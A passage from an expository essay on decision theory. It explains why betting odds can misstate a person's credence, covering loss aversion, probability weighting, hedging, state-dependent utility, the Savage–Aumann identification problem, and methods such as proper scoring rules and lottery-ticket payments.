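
If λ is 2, Dana needs a credence of 3,000/3,500, or about 0.86, to risk $1,500 for $500. A logarithmic bettor with $2,000 happens to need almost the same credence, but with loss aversion the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two sums, so Dana needs the same credence to risk $15 for $5. At even money she refuses both sides of the bet whenever her credence is between one third and two thirds, even if only a dollar is at stake. Reducing the stakes therefore removes the error from the curvature of utility but not the error from loss aversion.

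Another alternative is probability weighting, in which people treat a chance as larger or smaller than they believe it to be. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2009), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, used a formula from Tversky and Kahneman in which a chance p has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, people weight chances correctly. When γ is 0.7, they treat a 5% chance as about 11% and a 95% chance as about 86%. Someone with this γ and no other biases would pay about 11 cents for a $1 ticket on an event they think has a 5% chance. An observer would infer a credence of 0.11, more than twice the person's actual credence of 0.05.

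Asking for a selling price as well doesn't solve the problem. In the version of the theory called rank-dependent utility, a person applies w to the chance of the better outcome and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. For a seller, the better outcome is that the event doesn't happen. This has a 95% chance and a weight of 0.86, which leaves a weight of 0.14 for having to pay out, so the person won't sell for less than 14 cents. The buying and selling prices are both well above the credence of 0.05, and so is any figure between them. To correct the reading, the observer must learn the person's weighting function and work backwards from 0.11 to 0.05.

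### Comparable stakes

When two people bet at anything other than even odds, one risks more money than the other. The unequal sums set the odds, and they don't make the bet lopsided or its results less meaningful, as people sometimes think. Maria's break-even probability was 0.20 because she bet $20 on rain against Tom's $80. A forecaster who is more than 75% sure of something can show it by offering to risk $1,500 against $500, but not by offering an even-money bet.

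Even when two people stake equal sums, a difference in how much the money matters to them can distort what their bets reveal about their beliefs. Suppose two bettors with logarithmic utility consider an even-money bet of $1,000 each. One has $2,000 and needs a credence of 0.63 in a side to take it. The other has $200,000 and needs only 0.501. If the poorer one declines, the observer learns little, whereas a refusal by the richer one is good evidence that they don't think the bet favours them, assuming it takes no fees or effort to arrange. But $1,000 is a millionth of a billionaire's wealth, and a billionaire might accept the bet without considering the odds.

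Stakes can therefore be comparable, in that they matter to both bettors to a similar degree, even when the sums are quite unequal. If someone with $150,000 bets $1,500 against someone with $50,000 who bets $500, each risks 1% of their wealth. If both are logarithmic bettors, an observer who infers their beliefs from the odds is misled by less than 0.005 in probability about either one.

The stakes must also be small enough that risk aversion has little effect, and the approximation for logarithmic bettors suggests an upper limit. At even money, the credence such a bettor needs is 0.50 plus about a quarter of the fraction of wealth they stake. Someone with $10,000 could stake $400 and need a credence of about 0.51, and $400 is still enough to make most people think carefully. Small stakes reduce only the effect of curved utility, though. If losses count twice as much as equal gains for this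 person, they will need a credence of about two thirds whether they stake $400 or $4.

### Measuring attitude to risk along with belief

An observer who can't avoid these distortions can try to measure them. A common method is to offer people gambles with known probabilities, infer their attitude to risk from their choices, and then correct for that attitude in what they say or bet about an event whose probability is unknown.

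In mid-2006, Andersen and colleagues used bets to measure the credences of 25 students at the University of Central Florida. Each student had $10 to bet with each of nine imaginary bookmakers, whose odds implied probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The students had to put the whole $10 on one side or the other each time, and only one of the nine bets would count for real. A risk-neutral student with a credence of 0.35 would back the event with the first three bookmakers and bet against it with the other six, so the point at which a student switched sides should have revealed their credence to within 0.1.

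Forcing people to bet changes how caution affects the result. Suppose that a student has a credence of 0.75 and must bet $1 with a bookmaker whose odds imply 0.90. Backing the event returns $1.11 if it happens, and betting against it returns $10 if it doesn't. On average she would get 83 cents from the first bet and $2.50 from the second, so a risk-neutral student would bet against the event. But a cautious student may prefer a good chance of $1.11 to a poor chance of $10. If her utility for a return of y dollars is y^0.43, a degree of curvature that the authors took from earlier experiments with American students, the first bet is worth 0.78 to her and the second 0.67. She switches sides only where

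h/(1 − h) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/0.43),

with h as the bookmaker's probability. For p = 0.75 this gives an h of 0.93, so an observer who took her to be risk neutral would overestimate her credence by 0.18. If she could keep the dollar instead of betting, she would back the event only where h was below about 0.51, and an observer who took that as her limit would underestimate her credence by 0.24.

Each student also made 60 choices between gambles with known chances and prizes between −$8 and $8. The researchers then used maximum likelihood to find the risk attitudes and credences that would make all the observed choices most probable. The events included whether Donald Rumsfeld would resign as US defence secretary by the end of 2006, whether Tiger Woods would win the US Open and whether Brazil would win the World Cup. If the students were risk neutral, their bets implied average credences of 0.54,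 0.50 and 0.46.

Judging from the gambles, however, more of the students liked risk than disliked it, although the most common attitude was close to neutral. People who like risk and have to bet are drawn to the long shot, so their bets make them seem less certain than they are. Correcting for this changed the distribution of credences substantially. Andersen and colleagues called such inferences fragile, as they were almost bound to be with only 25 students and nine sets of odds. Even if the researchers had known that a student's utility was y^0.43, a student who backed the event with all nine bookmakers could have had any credence from about 0.73 to 1.

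The same researchers ran a larger experiment with 140 students in the week before the 2008 US presidential election. The students made 45 choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100, and reported probabilities under rules that also paid up to $100. About half faced the squared penalty, and the rest faced a penalty proportional to the error itself. The researchers estimated the students' credences under two models, one in which people maximise expected utility and one that adds probability weighting.

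| Event | Average report | Corrected, expected utility | Corrected, with probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama wins | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Winner leads the popular vote by at least 5 points | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads by at least 10 points | 28% | 18% | 5% |

Under the squared penalty, a risk-averse student may report 71% while believing that Obama has about an 80% chance of winning. A student who reports 71% gets $91.59 if Obama wins and $49.59 if he loses. Raising the report by one percentage point would add about 58 cents to the payment if he wins and subtract about $1.42 if he loses. A risk-neutral student would therefore report 71% only if the odds of an Obama win were 1.42 to 0.58, or about 2.4 to 1. But with the utility function that Andersen and colleagues estimated, an extra dollar is worth about one and a half times as much to someone who has $49.59 as to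 someone who has $91.59. A student with this utility function who reports 71% must therefore think the odds are about 3.8 to 1, a credence of 0.79. Reports near 50% need less correction because the two payments are nearly equal.

Prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on election results, implied that Obama had about an 85% chance of winning that week. This suggests that the researchers were right to correct the average report upwards, but it doesn't show which model is better, because 85% lies between the two corrected figures. The true chance was also unknown, unlike with the dice in Ouagadougou. The choice of model moved the estimate by 13 percentage points, more than the simpler model's 9-point correction to the raw report.

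Uncertainty about the students' risk attitudes also makes estimates of their credences less certain. For the 5-point lead, the standard error of the estimated credence was 0.054 when the researchers treated risk attitudes as known, and 0.079 when they accounted for the uncertainty in estimating them.

These students' utility function is a poor guide to how they would treat a much larger bet. The researchers defined it over the prizes alone and estimated relative risk aversion of 0.49 at $25 and 0.81 at $100. A bettor with logarithmic utility would be equally cautious if their total wealth were about $50 in the first case and $120 in the second. Most of the students presumably owned more than that, so the estimates describe how they treated prizes in an experiment. Rabin's argument is a reason not to use them to predict how the same people would treat a bet of $1,500.

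Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, corrected reports without choosing between such models. They first asked people to report probabilities for events with known chances, under the same payment rule they would use later. If someone reports 60% for a known chance of 70%, the researchers read a later report of 60% from that person as a credence of 70%. This corrects for curved utility and probability weighting together, but every person must answer their own set of practice questions. The method also assumes that people distort known and unknown chances in the same way, which the dice experiment gives some reason to doubt. Armantier and Treich described a 25% chance to the same students both as a number from 1 to 25 and as a sum of two dice between 2 and 6. Across the range of chances, reports were further from the truth when the students had to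 work with sums, so a correction based on easy questions may be too small for hard ones.

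## Hedging and money whose value depends on the outcome

Correcting for a bettor's attitude to risk still leaves out whatever else they stand to gain or lose from the event. In a series of blog posts in 2012 and 2013, economists argued about how much this matters. The debate began when the election forecaster Nate Silver, whose model gave Barack Obama a high chance of re-election, offered to bet one of his critics. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which published Silver's blog, thought this inappropriate. Alex Tabarrok defended the offer in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that betting costs people who don't mean what they say more than it costs people who do, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

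One worry was that a bet would give Silver an interest in the result. Tabarrok replied that Silver should be willing to take either side at his own model's odds, so a coin toss could decide which side he got. Silver would then have no reason to favour a candidate before the toss, but he would have no reason to quote accurate odds either. Suppose he believes that Obama has a 60% chance but charges $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if Obama wins. He expects to lose $15 if the coin makes him the buyer and to gain $15 if it makes him the seller, so his average expected gain is zero, as it would be at any other price. He has a reason to quote $60 only if a critic chooses the side, as in de Finetti's method.

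In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (May 2013), the economist Noah Smith challenged the claim that bets reveal beliefs. He had bet the economist Brad DeLong that US inflation would go above 5% by July 2015, at odds of 50 to 1 in his favour. An observer who knew only about this bet would conclude that his credence in high inflation was at least 1/51, or about 2%. But he had also made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, giving odds of 25 to 1, which taken alone would suggest a credence of at most 1/26, or about 4%. If inflation went above 5%, he would win 50 pizza dinners and lose 25, and if it didn't, he would win one and lose one. Someone with almost any credence would be glad to hold both bets, so they don't show that his was between 2% and 4%.

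Noah Smith's general point was that we should judge a bet together with everything else the bettor owns. Even without the second bet, his bet with DeLong could have been a hedge against inflation he did not expect if he had cash in the bank, which loses value when prices rise.

### Hawking's insurance policy

The physicist Stephen Hawking made a bet of this kind with Kip Thorne of Caltech in December 1974. Hawking bet that Cygnus X-1, a powerful source of X-rays in our galaxy, was not a black hole, although both men were fairly certain that it was, according to National Geographic (2018). He had done a great deal of work on black holes, and if they did not exist, that work would be wasted but he would win four years of the magazine *Private Eye* as consolation. The handwritten terms, as Vice quotes them, record that he "desires an insurance policy".

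The odds leave it unclear whether Hawking was betting against his own beliefs, as people often say he was. He risked a one-year subscription to *Penthouse* to win a four-year subscription to *Private Eye*. If a year of either magazine was worth the same to him, his break-even probability that Cygnus X-1 was not a black hole was 1/5. He could have been 79% sure that it was a black hole and still have expected to gain from the bet, even if he didn't value it as insurance. If he was 90% sure, a year's subscription had to be worth at least 2.25 times as much to him in the disappointing outcome to avoid an expected loss, because 0.1 × 4 × 2.25 = 0.9 × 1.

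### Whether people bet with everything they own in mind

In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, the economist Bryan Caplan replied to Noah Smith that nobody can work out a stranger's views on economic policy from their investments, and that most people rarely change their investments although they change their minds all the time. He concluded that people consider each decision separately. Someone who bets on inflation thinks hard about inflation and hardly at all about their bank balance, so the bet is good evidence of what they believe. On this view, Smith's argument applies to few people other than sophisticated investors.

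Tabarrok replied in *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that hardly anyone can do what Noah Smith did, because cancelling a bet requires another bet on the same event, and usually there isn't one. Tabarrok had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and no market offered the other side of that bet. Eli Dourado agreed in *Some points on betting* that a single bet needn't reveal a belief, but argued that bets still add information because they are hard to replicate with assets people already have.

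This is a good answer to the pair of inflation bets but not to Hawking's case, because he didn't need to find a second bet on black holes when his career already was one. Caplan's answer applies to cases like his only as a claim about what most people think about when they bet, and Hawking was evidently thinking about his career.

Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, also thought that a person's largest investments were their work and how they spent their time. He used Caplan's argument about inertia against him. If people don't bother to fine-tune their investments, a small bet also matters too little for them to care about, and they may place it for the same reasons they cheer for a sports team.

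Caplan may well be right about most casual bets. But when a bettor does take outside stakes into account, we can calculate how far the odds will be from their credence.

### How far an outside stake moves the odds

Suppose Elena's credence in an economic boom next year is 0.60. She will have $200,000 if there is a boom and $100,000 if there isn't, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. We want to find the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a small ticket that pays $1 if there is a boom.

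Let p be her credence, x the price of the ticket, W₁ her wealth in a boom, and W₀ her wealth otherwise. Her marginal utility u′(W) is the value to her of one extra dollar when she has W dollars.

1. If there is a boom, buying the ticket gains her 1 − x dollars, each worth u′(W₁).
2. If there isn't, it loses her x dollars, each worth u′(W₀).
3. She is indifferent when p(1 − x)u′(W₁) = (1 − p)x·u′(W₀).

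This rearranges to

x/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p) × u′(W₁)/u′(W₀).

The implied odds equal the odds that match her credence, multiplied by the marginal utility of money if the event happens and divided by its marginal utility if it doesn't. With logarithmic utility, u′(W) is 1/W, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to Elena in a boom as otherwise. Her credence corresponds to odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Halving this gives implied odds of 0.75, which correspond to a price of 0.75/1.75, or about 43 cents. An observer would conclude from this price that Elena thinks a boom is less likely than not, although her credence is 60%.

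She would even bet $1,000 against a boom at even money. She would lose $200 on average, but the bet would raise her expected utility because she would win $1,000 when she was relatively poor and lose it when she was relatively rich.

The table gives the implied probability for other people with Elena's credence and utility function.

| Wealth in a boom compared with wealth otherwise | Implied probability of a boom |
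|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.75 |
| The same | 0.60 |
| 10% more | 0.58 |
| 50% more | 0.50 |
| Twice as much | 0.43 |
| Four times as much | 0.27 |

A 10% difference in wealth changes the figure by only about 0.02. For most people and most public questions, the difference is probably smaller.

An outside stake has this effect only if it changes what money is worth to the bettor. Noah Smith wrote that he might bet on Sarah Palin to win the presidency as partial compensation for how sad her victory would make him. The bet is a hedge only if an extra dollar would help him more when he was sad. If a dollar would do him as much good under President Palin as under anyone else, his price for a ticket on her would equal his credence that she would win, however unhappy her victory would make him.

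People's outside stakes can also make them appear to disagree when they don't. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, notes that Democrats and Republicans regularly give very different probabilities for political events, even when researchers pay them for accuracy. They may believe different things, or they may value the payment differently depending on who wins. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both think an election is a toss-up, and each would value a prize 1.5 times as much if their own party won. The Democrat will price a Democratic win at 0.60 and the Republican at 0.40. If they instead valued the money more after a defeat, as consolation, each might seem to expect the other side to win.

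Economists call a price like Elena's 0.43 a risk-neutral probability, because a risk-neutral person with a credence of 0.43 and no outside stake would trade at the same price. *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (Pennock and Wellman, 2000) defines the risk-neutral probability of each outcome, for any number of outcomes, as the person's credence in it times their marginal utility in it, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Omar, another logarithmic bettor, expects to have $50,000 in a recession, $100,000 if the economy stagnates and $200,000 in a boom.

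| Outcome | Omar's credence | Credence divided by wealth in thousands | Price of a $1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 0.20 | 0.0040 | $0.42 |
| Stagnation | 0.30 | 0.0030 | $0.32 |
| Boom | 0.50 | 0.0025 | $0.26 |

Omar thinks a boom is the most likely outcome and a recession the least likely, but his price is highest for a recession and lowest for a boom. His prices add up to a dollar, so an observer would see nothing odd about them.

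In 1988 Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that people's utilities affect the probabilities they report, and not only through the payments for reporting. Pennock and Wellman describe the result as showing that all the standard methods of measuring belief with money, including de Finetti's, recover risk-neutral probabilities rather than credences. They also observe that people trade both to insure themselves and to profit from prices they think are wrong, and that these two motives are largely inseparable.

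### Dollars and yen

The observer could avoid the problem by paying Elena in something worth the same to her in a boom as in a slump. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Kadane published an example in 1990 that shows why it is hard to know what that would be. In a version of their example, a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader named Kenji bets on which.

1. Kenji is indifferent among three tickets. One pays $1 if the rate is 100, one pays $1 if it is 125, and one pays $1 if it is 150.
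2. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Kenji at every rate concludes that his credence in each rate is 1/3.
3. Kenji can exchange his winnings. He must therefore also be indifferent among a ticket that pays ¥100 if the rate is 100, one that pays ¥125 if it is 125, and one that pays ¥150 if it is 150.
4. He needs a larger prize in yen to be equally happy with a ticket on the rate of 150. If all three tickets paid ¥1,000, their values to him would therefore be in the proportions 1/100 to 1/125 to 1/150.
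5. An observer who assumes that a yen is worth the same to Kenji at every rate scales these numbers to add up to 1, and concludes that his credences are about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27.

Both observers have done the arithmetic correctly, and Kenji's bets are consistent. If he pays his rent in dollars, 1/3 is probably closer to what he believes, and if he lives in Tokyo, the other figures probably are. More bets would not show which is closer, because his choices among yen tickets follow from his choices among dollar tickets and the exchange rates. To tell, an observer has to know something about Kenji's life that isn't in his bets.

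### Choices that fit more than one belief

Savage (1954) proved that anyone whose preferences among bets meet certain conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility with a particular set of probabilities. Those probabilities are unique only if we also assume that a prize has the same utility whatever happens, so the theorem does not show that odds reveal beliefs when the value of money depends on the outcome. Robert Aumann put a difficult case to Savage in a private letter, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops it into four versions.

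A surgeon's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances and asks a decision theorist to infer it from the surgeon's bets. If she lives, winning x dollars will be worth x to him. If she dies, money may have a different value to him, which economists call state-dependent utility.

| How he would react to her death | Value to him of winning $x if she dies | His credence that she will die | What an observer infers from his bets |
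|---|---|---|---|
| He would become more cautious | √x | 1/2 | Different answers for different prizes |
| He would give up worldly things | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Nothing would matter to him | The same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
| He would enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious husband's choice between two bets can depend on the size of the prize. One bet pays if his wife dies, which he thinks has a chance of 0.5. The other pays if she lives and he also draws the one red ball from a bag of five, which he thinks has a chance of 0.10. If the prize is $100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × √100, or 5, to him, and the second is worth 0.1 × 100, or 10. He chooses the second bet, as if he thought it more likely to pay. If the prize is $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, and he chooses the first.

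The husband who would give up worldly things would rather not receive any money after her death. A $1 ticket on her death is worth −1/3 to him, less than a ticket on something that cannot happen. Both he and the cautious husband break one of Savage's conditions, so an observer who offers them enough bets can at least discover that the usual method doesn't apply.

The other two husbands satisfy all the conditions. If nothing would matter to a man after his wife's death, he is indifferent between a ticket that pays if she dies and no ticket. He chooses as he would if certain that she would live. Baccelli also describes an expert on a country's politics who thinks a particular candidate will win and dreads this so much that no payment would mean anything to her if it happened. Her bets would badly mislead anyone who used them to forecast the election.

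The husband who would enjoy everything half as much shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a bet gives him a dollars if his wife lives and b dollars if she dies. With a credence of 1/2 in each outcome, he values the bet at

½a + ½(b/2) = a/2 + b/4.

Now imagine a second man who thinks his wife has only a 1/3 chance of dying, and to whom money would be worth the same either way. He values the same bet at

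⅔a + ⅓b,

which is 4/3 of the first man's figure, whatever a and b are. The two men therefore rank all possible bets in the same order. They will make the same choices at any odds and for any sums, although one thinks the operation is a toss-up and the other thinks it will probably succeed.

The same adjustment works for anyone who maximises expected utility. If we multiply their credence in one outcome by any positive number, divide the utility of every prize in that outcome by the same number, and rescale the credences to add up to 1, the new beliefs and values lead to the same choices as the old ones. Economists call this the identification problem. According to Baccelli, the only thing an observer can safely conclude from a person's choices among bets is that the person gives a probability above zero to any event in which they care which prize they get.

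Savage replied that we have described the prizes wrongly. The husband wins "$50 and my wife is dead" or "$50 and my wife is alive", not just $50, and each of these prizes has a fixed value. But Savage's method requires people to rank bets that give the same prize in every outcome, and here that would include a bet that gives "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. Baccelli also objects that the new description makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although economists who study insurance use the idea routinely.

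Other theorists have given up on separating beliefs from values and measure only the product of the two. That is enough to predict how the husband will bet, but it doesn't help his wife decide whether to have the operation.

### Ways to recover the credence

To correct Elena's odds, an observer needs to know both how much money she would have in each outcome and how her utility depends on money. If her utility is logarithmic, the observer can double her implied odds of 0.75 to get 1.5, which corresponds to her true credence of 0.60. The same price and wealth would correspond to a credence of about 0.51 for someone with constant relative risk aversion of 0.5, and 0.75 for someone with relative risk aversion of 2.

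If Elena could make very large trades, the observer would not need to know this. At a price of 60 cents, she would sell exactly 100,000 tickets, because she would then have $160,000 whether or not there was a boom. Any risk-averse person who values money in the same way in both outcomes will insure completely when the price equals their credence. So the observer could find Elena's credence by looking for the price at which she insured completely. But few people could make a trade of that size, and much of a person's wealth consists of future earnings that nobody can look up. The method would also fail for the husband who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died, since he might have the same amount of money either way.

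A smaller bet reduces the error from curved utility when the bettor has no outside stake, but it doesn't correct Elena's price, because the formula for her price doesn't include the size of the bet. She would pay about 43% of the prize for a $1 ticket or a $100 ticket. *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (Nau, 1995) considers what an observer could learn from all the small gambles a person would accept. The observer learns the person's probabilities distorted by marginal utility, and their utilities distorted by the same amount in the opposite direction. The two distortions cancel, so the observer can work out which decision would be best for the person, but not what the person believes.

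Comparing bets on different events can uncover some kinds of state-dependent utility. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* proposes a test based on the prize a person regards as halfway in value between two others. The person passes if that prize is the same for bets on one event as for bets on another. The cautious husband would fail, since the prize halfway between nothing and $100 is $50 for him if his wife lives and $25 if she dies. The husband who would enjoy everything half as much would pass, since his halfway prize is $50 in both cases, but an observer who read his credence from his odds would still get 1/3 instead of 1/2. Elena would fail only narrowly. For her, the prize halfway between nothing and $10,000 is about $4,939 in a boom and $4,881 otherwise, and probably no one could answer that precisely.

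Paying people in something of constant value would solve the problem if we could find it. Ramsey's method depends on having such a prize. For a bet on tomorrow's weather, a dinner next month will probably do. A suitable prize is much harder to find for a bet on a boom, which could affect Elena's income, her job and the price of almost everything she buys. Adjusting the payment for inflation would let it buy the same goods in either case, but she would still need those goods more in a slump. Tsakas points out that offering people a larger or smaller chance of winning a fixed prize has the same weakness, because they may value the prize differently in different outcomes. As Kenji's bets show, an observer can't find out which prizes have constant value just by watching what people choose.

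The remaining possibility is to use evidence other than choices. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people about imaginary situations in which the chances are given. We might ask the husband to suppose that his wife has a 50% chance of dying, and ask whether he would prefer $50 if she lives or $100 if she dies. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, he will be indifferent. The man who would value money equally either way will prefer the $100. Although their real bets are identical, their different answers show how each values money. The observer can then correct the real bets for this to find each man's credence.

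This works only if the husband can put aside his own opinion of her chances. To fix his credence uniquely, Karni and Schmeidler's method also needs him to compare situations with different chances of survival. For example, it might ask whether he prefers "$100 and she lives" to "nothing and she dies". He can give an answer, but nobody could ever offer him that choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution will need preferences like this, at least for people who have no influence over the event. (In a later paper, Baccelli argued that some models of belief are less exposed to the problem than others, and that it can be solved even for people without such influence.)

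Karni and Schmeidler's method requires us to trust what the husband says about impossible choices, so it may seem simpler to ask him how likely he thinks his wife is to die. Baccelli replies that the method still relies partly on real choices, so it has some connection with the beliefs he would act on. This is a reason to prefer it to a direct question when he might not be candid. When we have no reason to doubt him, the direct question seems at least as good.

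Tsakas's more modest method tests whether a person's report is too high or too low, without trying to find their credence. Suppose a Democrat has reported a 70% chance that her candidate will win, under a rule that gives her a chance at a fixed prize. The researcher then offers her a choice between two coin tosses.

- In one, heads means that she gets the prize and the researcher also donates to her candidate's campaign, and tails means that neither happens.
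- In the other, heads means that she gets the prize and there is no donation, and tails means that there is a donation and she gets no prize.

Both options give her the same chance of the prize and the campaign the same chance of the donation, so neither one alone can explain her choice. The options differ only in whether she gets the prize when the donation has made her candidate more likely to win. If she prefers the prize with the donation, the prize must be worth more to her after a victory, so her report of 70% was too high. If she prefers the prize without the donation, her report was too low, and if she is indifferent, it was accurate. The researcher doesn't need to know how much the donation helps, but does need a way to influence the event that the person will find credible.

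Tsakas (2023) then proposed a way of finding the credence itself. It uses a proxy, a second event that the person has no stake in once they know how the first one turned out. Suppose a coin toss in a medical trial decides whether the surgeon's wife has a new operation or the old one. Her husband won't know which she is having. He thinks she has an 80% chance of surviving the new operation and a 40% chance of surviving the old one, so his credence that she will live is 0.60. The observer, who doesn't know any of this, asks him to price two $1 tickets on her having the new operation.

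1. The seller refunds the price of the first ticket unless she lives. He thinks she has a 0.40 chance of having the new operation and living, out of a 0.60 chance of living, so he prices this ticket at 2/3 of a dollar.
2. The seller refunds the price of the second ticket unless she dies. He thinks she has a 0.10 chance of having the new operation and dying, out of a 0.40 chance of dying, so he prices this ticket at 1/4 of a dollar.
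3. Let s be his credence that she will live. His overall credence in the new operation must be ⅔s + ¼(1 − s), and because a coin decides it, this must equal ½.
4. The solution is s = 0.60.

The method works even though he would enjoy money half as much after her death. He can win or lose money on the first ticket only if she lives, and on the second only if she dies, so the dollars he could win on either ticket are worth as much to him as the dollars he could lose on it. The observer has to assume that he trusts the coin, and that once he knows whether she survived, money is worth the same to him whichever operation she had. His bets can't confirm this. He might have recommended the new operation, for example, and feel so much worse if she died after having it that he would enjoy money less. But this is a much weaker assumption than that money is worth the same to him whether she lives or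 dies. The method doesn't work for the husband to whom nothing would matter after her death, because he would be equally content with any price for the second ticket.

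## Methods designed to elicit beliefs better than an ordinary bet

Statisticians and economists have designed several ways of paying for forecasts that avoid some of the problems with ordinary bets. In most, a person states a probability and receives a payment that depends on that probability and on what happens. The person has no opponent to negotiate with, and the observer gets a specific probability instead of only an upper or lower bound on it.

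### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if a risk-neutral person does best by reporting their true credence. The best known is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts. This is the rule with the squared penalty that the students in Ouagadougou faced. If r is the reported probability, the forecaster receives

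a − b(1 − r)² if the event happens, and a − br² if it doesn't,

where a and b set the size of the payments. For someone with a credence of p, the expected payment is

a − b[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = a − bp(1 − p) − b(r − p)².

The report r affects only the last term. That term is zero when r equals p and reduces the payment otherwise, so a risk-neutral person should report p.

The error has to be squared because a penalty proportional to the error itself would reward exaggeration. Under such a penalty, someone with a credence of 0.60 who reported 0.60 would have an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. Reporting 1 would reduce it to 0.40, so a risk-neutral person would claim to be certain.

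De Finetti and Savage's 200 tickets are an example of the quadratic rule. Someone who buys the k cheapest tickets on A and the 100 − k cheapest tickets against A makes a profit of 4,950 − (100 − k)² euros if A is true and 4,950 − k² euros if it is false. These are the quadratic payments for a report of k/100, with a = 4,950 and b = 10,000. The person with a credence of 0.63 makes €3,581 if A is true and €981 if it is false.

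In 1989 Mark Schervish proved that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is equivalent to a bundle of small bets at all possible odds. Reporting 0.63 amounts to betting on the event at every price below 63% of the prize and against it at every higher price. The rules differ only in the size of the bet at each price. The quadratic rule makes all the bets the same size. The logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, makes the bets at extreme odds larger, so it gives forecasters a stronger reason to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

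The bundle of small bets in a proper scoring rule thus reveals the price at which a person would switch sides, which a single bet does not. But each small bet still reflects the person's beliefs only if the other conditions hold, including risk neutrality and no outside stakes.

Two people who disagree can also score both their forecasts with a scoring rule and have the lower scorer pay the difference. Suppose two colleagues have credences of 0.30 and 0.60 and agree on a quadratic rule with b equal to $100. If both report honestly, the colleague at 0.60 receives $33 if the event happens and pays $27 if it doesn't. This is an ordinary bet with a pot of $60 and a break-even probability of 0.45, halfway between their credences. Halving their disagreement would halve the pot. Each colleague's report affects only their own score, so neither can expect to gain by exaggerating, even if they know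 what the other will report.

### Matching probabilities

In another method, people compare a bet with a lottery. Suppose Priya, whose credence in rain is 0.40, has a bet that pays $100 if it rains. A researcher asks her for the lowest chance of winning $100 in a lottery that she would accept in exchange. To give her a reason to answer honestly, the researcher draws a number at random between 0 and 1. If the number is higher than her answer, she trades the bet for a lottery whose chance of winning $100 equals that number. Otherwise she keeps the bet.

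If she answers 0.50 and the draw is 0.45, she keeps a bet she thinks has a 40% chance when she could have had a 45% chance. If she answers 0.30 and the draw is 0.35, she has to give up her bet for a worse lottery. In general, someone with a credence of p who answers x wins with probability

xp + (1 − x²)/2 = ½ + p²/2 − (x − p)²/2,

which is highest when x equals p. Edi Karni analysed the method formally in 2009, and Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, trace the idea back to the economist David Grether in 1981.

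Priya will end up with either $100 or nothing, so whatever her attitude to risk, she should want the best chance of the $100. The method even works for Bob, who would pay only 10 cents for a $1 ticket on heads. He dislikes a bet on a fair coin exactly as much as a lottery with a 50% chance, so he will answer 0.50.

But the method doesn't remove ambiguity aversion, because people must compare an unknown chance with a known one. Someone whose credence in rain ranges from 0.20 to 0.50, and who judges each bet by its worst case, will answer 0.20 for rain and 0.50 for a dry day, which add up to 0.70 rather than 1.

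### Payment in lottery tickets

Cedric Smith had proposed a more general version of this idea in 1961. Instead of paying people money, a researcher can give them tickets that each add, say, one percentage point to their chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who maximises expected utility should therefore value every ticket equally and behave as if risk neutral about tickets, whatever their attitude to risking money.

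Hossain and Okui applied this to scoring rules. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins the prize if the forecast's squared error is smaller than that number, so a squared error of 0.04 gives a 96% chance of winning. The table shows the chance of winning for some reported probabilities that a ball will be red.

| Reported probability of red | Chance of the prize if red | Chance of the prize if not red |
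|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% |

Someone with a credence of 0.80 has an 84% chance of winning the prize if they report 0.80, an 83% chance if they report 0.70, and a 75% chance if they report 0.50. Hossain and Okui proved that honesty is also best for people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they always prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one.

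They tested the method on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw how many balls of each colour were in an urn and reported the probability of drawing a particular colour, once under the ticket rule and once under the quadratic rule with money. The reports were closer to the true chances under the ticket rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same when each person faced only one of the rules.

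Experiments on whether tickets make people risk neutral have had mixed results. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995), in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, paid one group in money and another in tickets for choosing between lotteries and putting values on them. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality, and the gap widened when people could easily look up expected values. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, used a simpler design and found that tickets moved people significantly towards risk neutrality.

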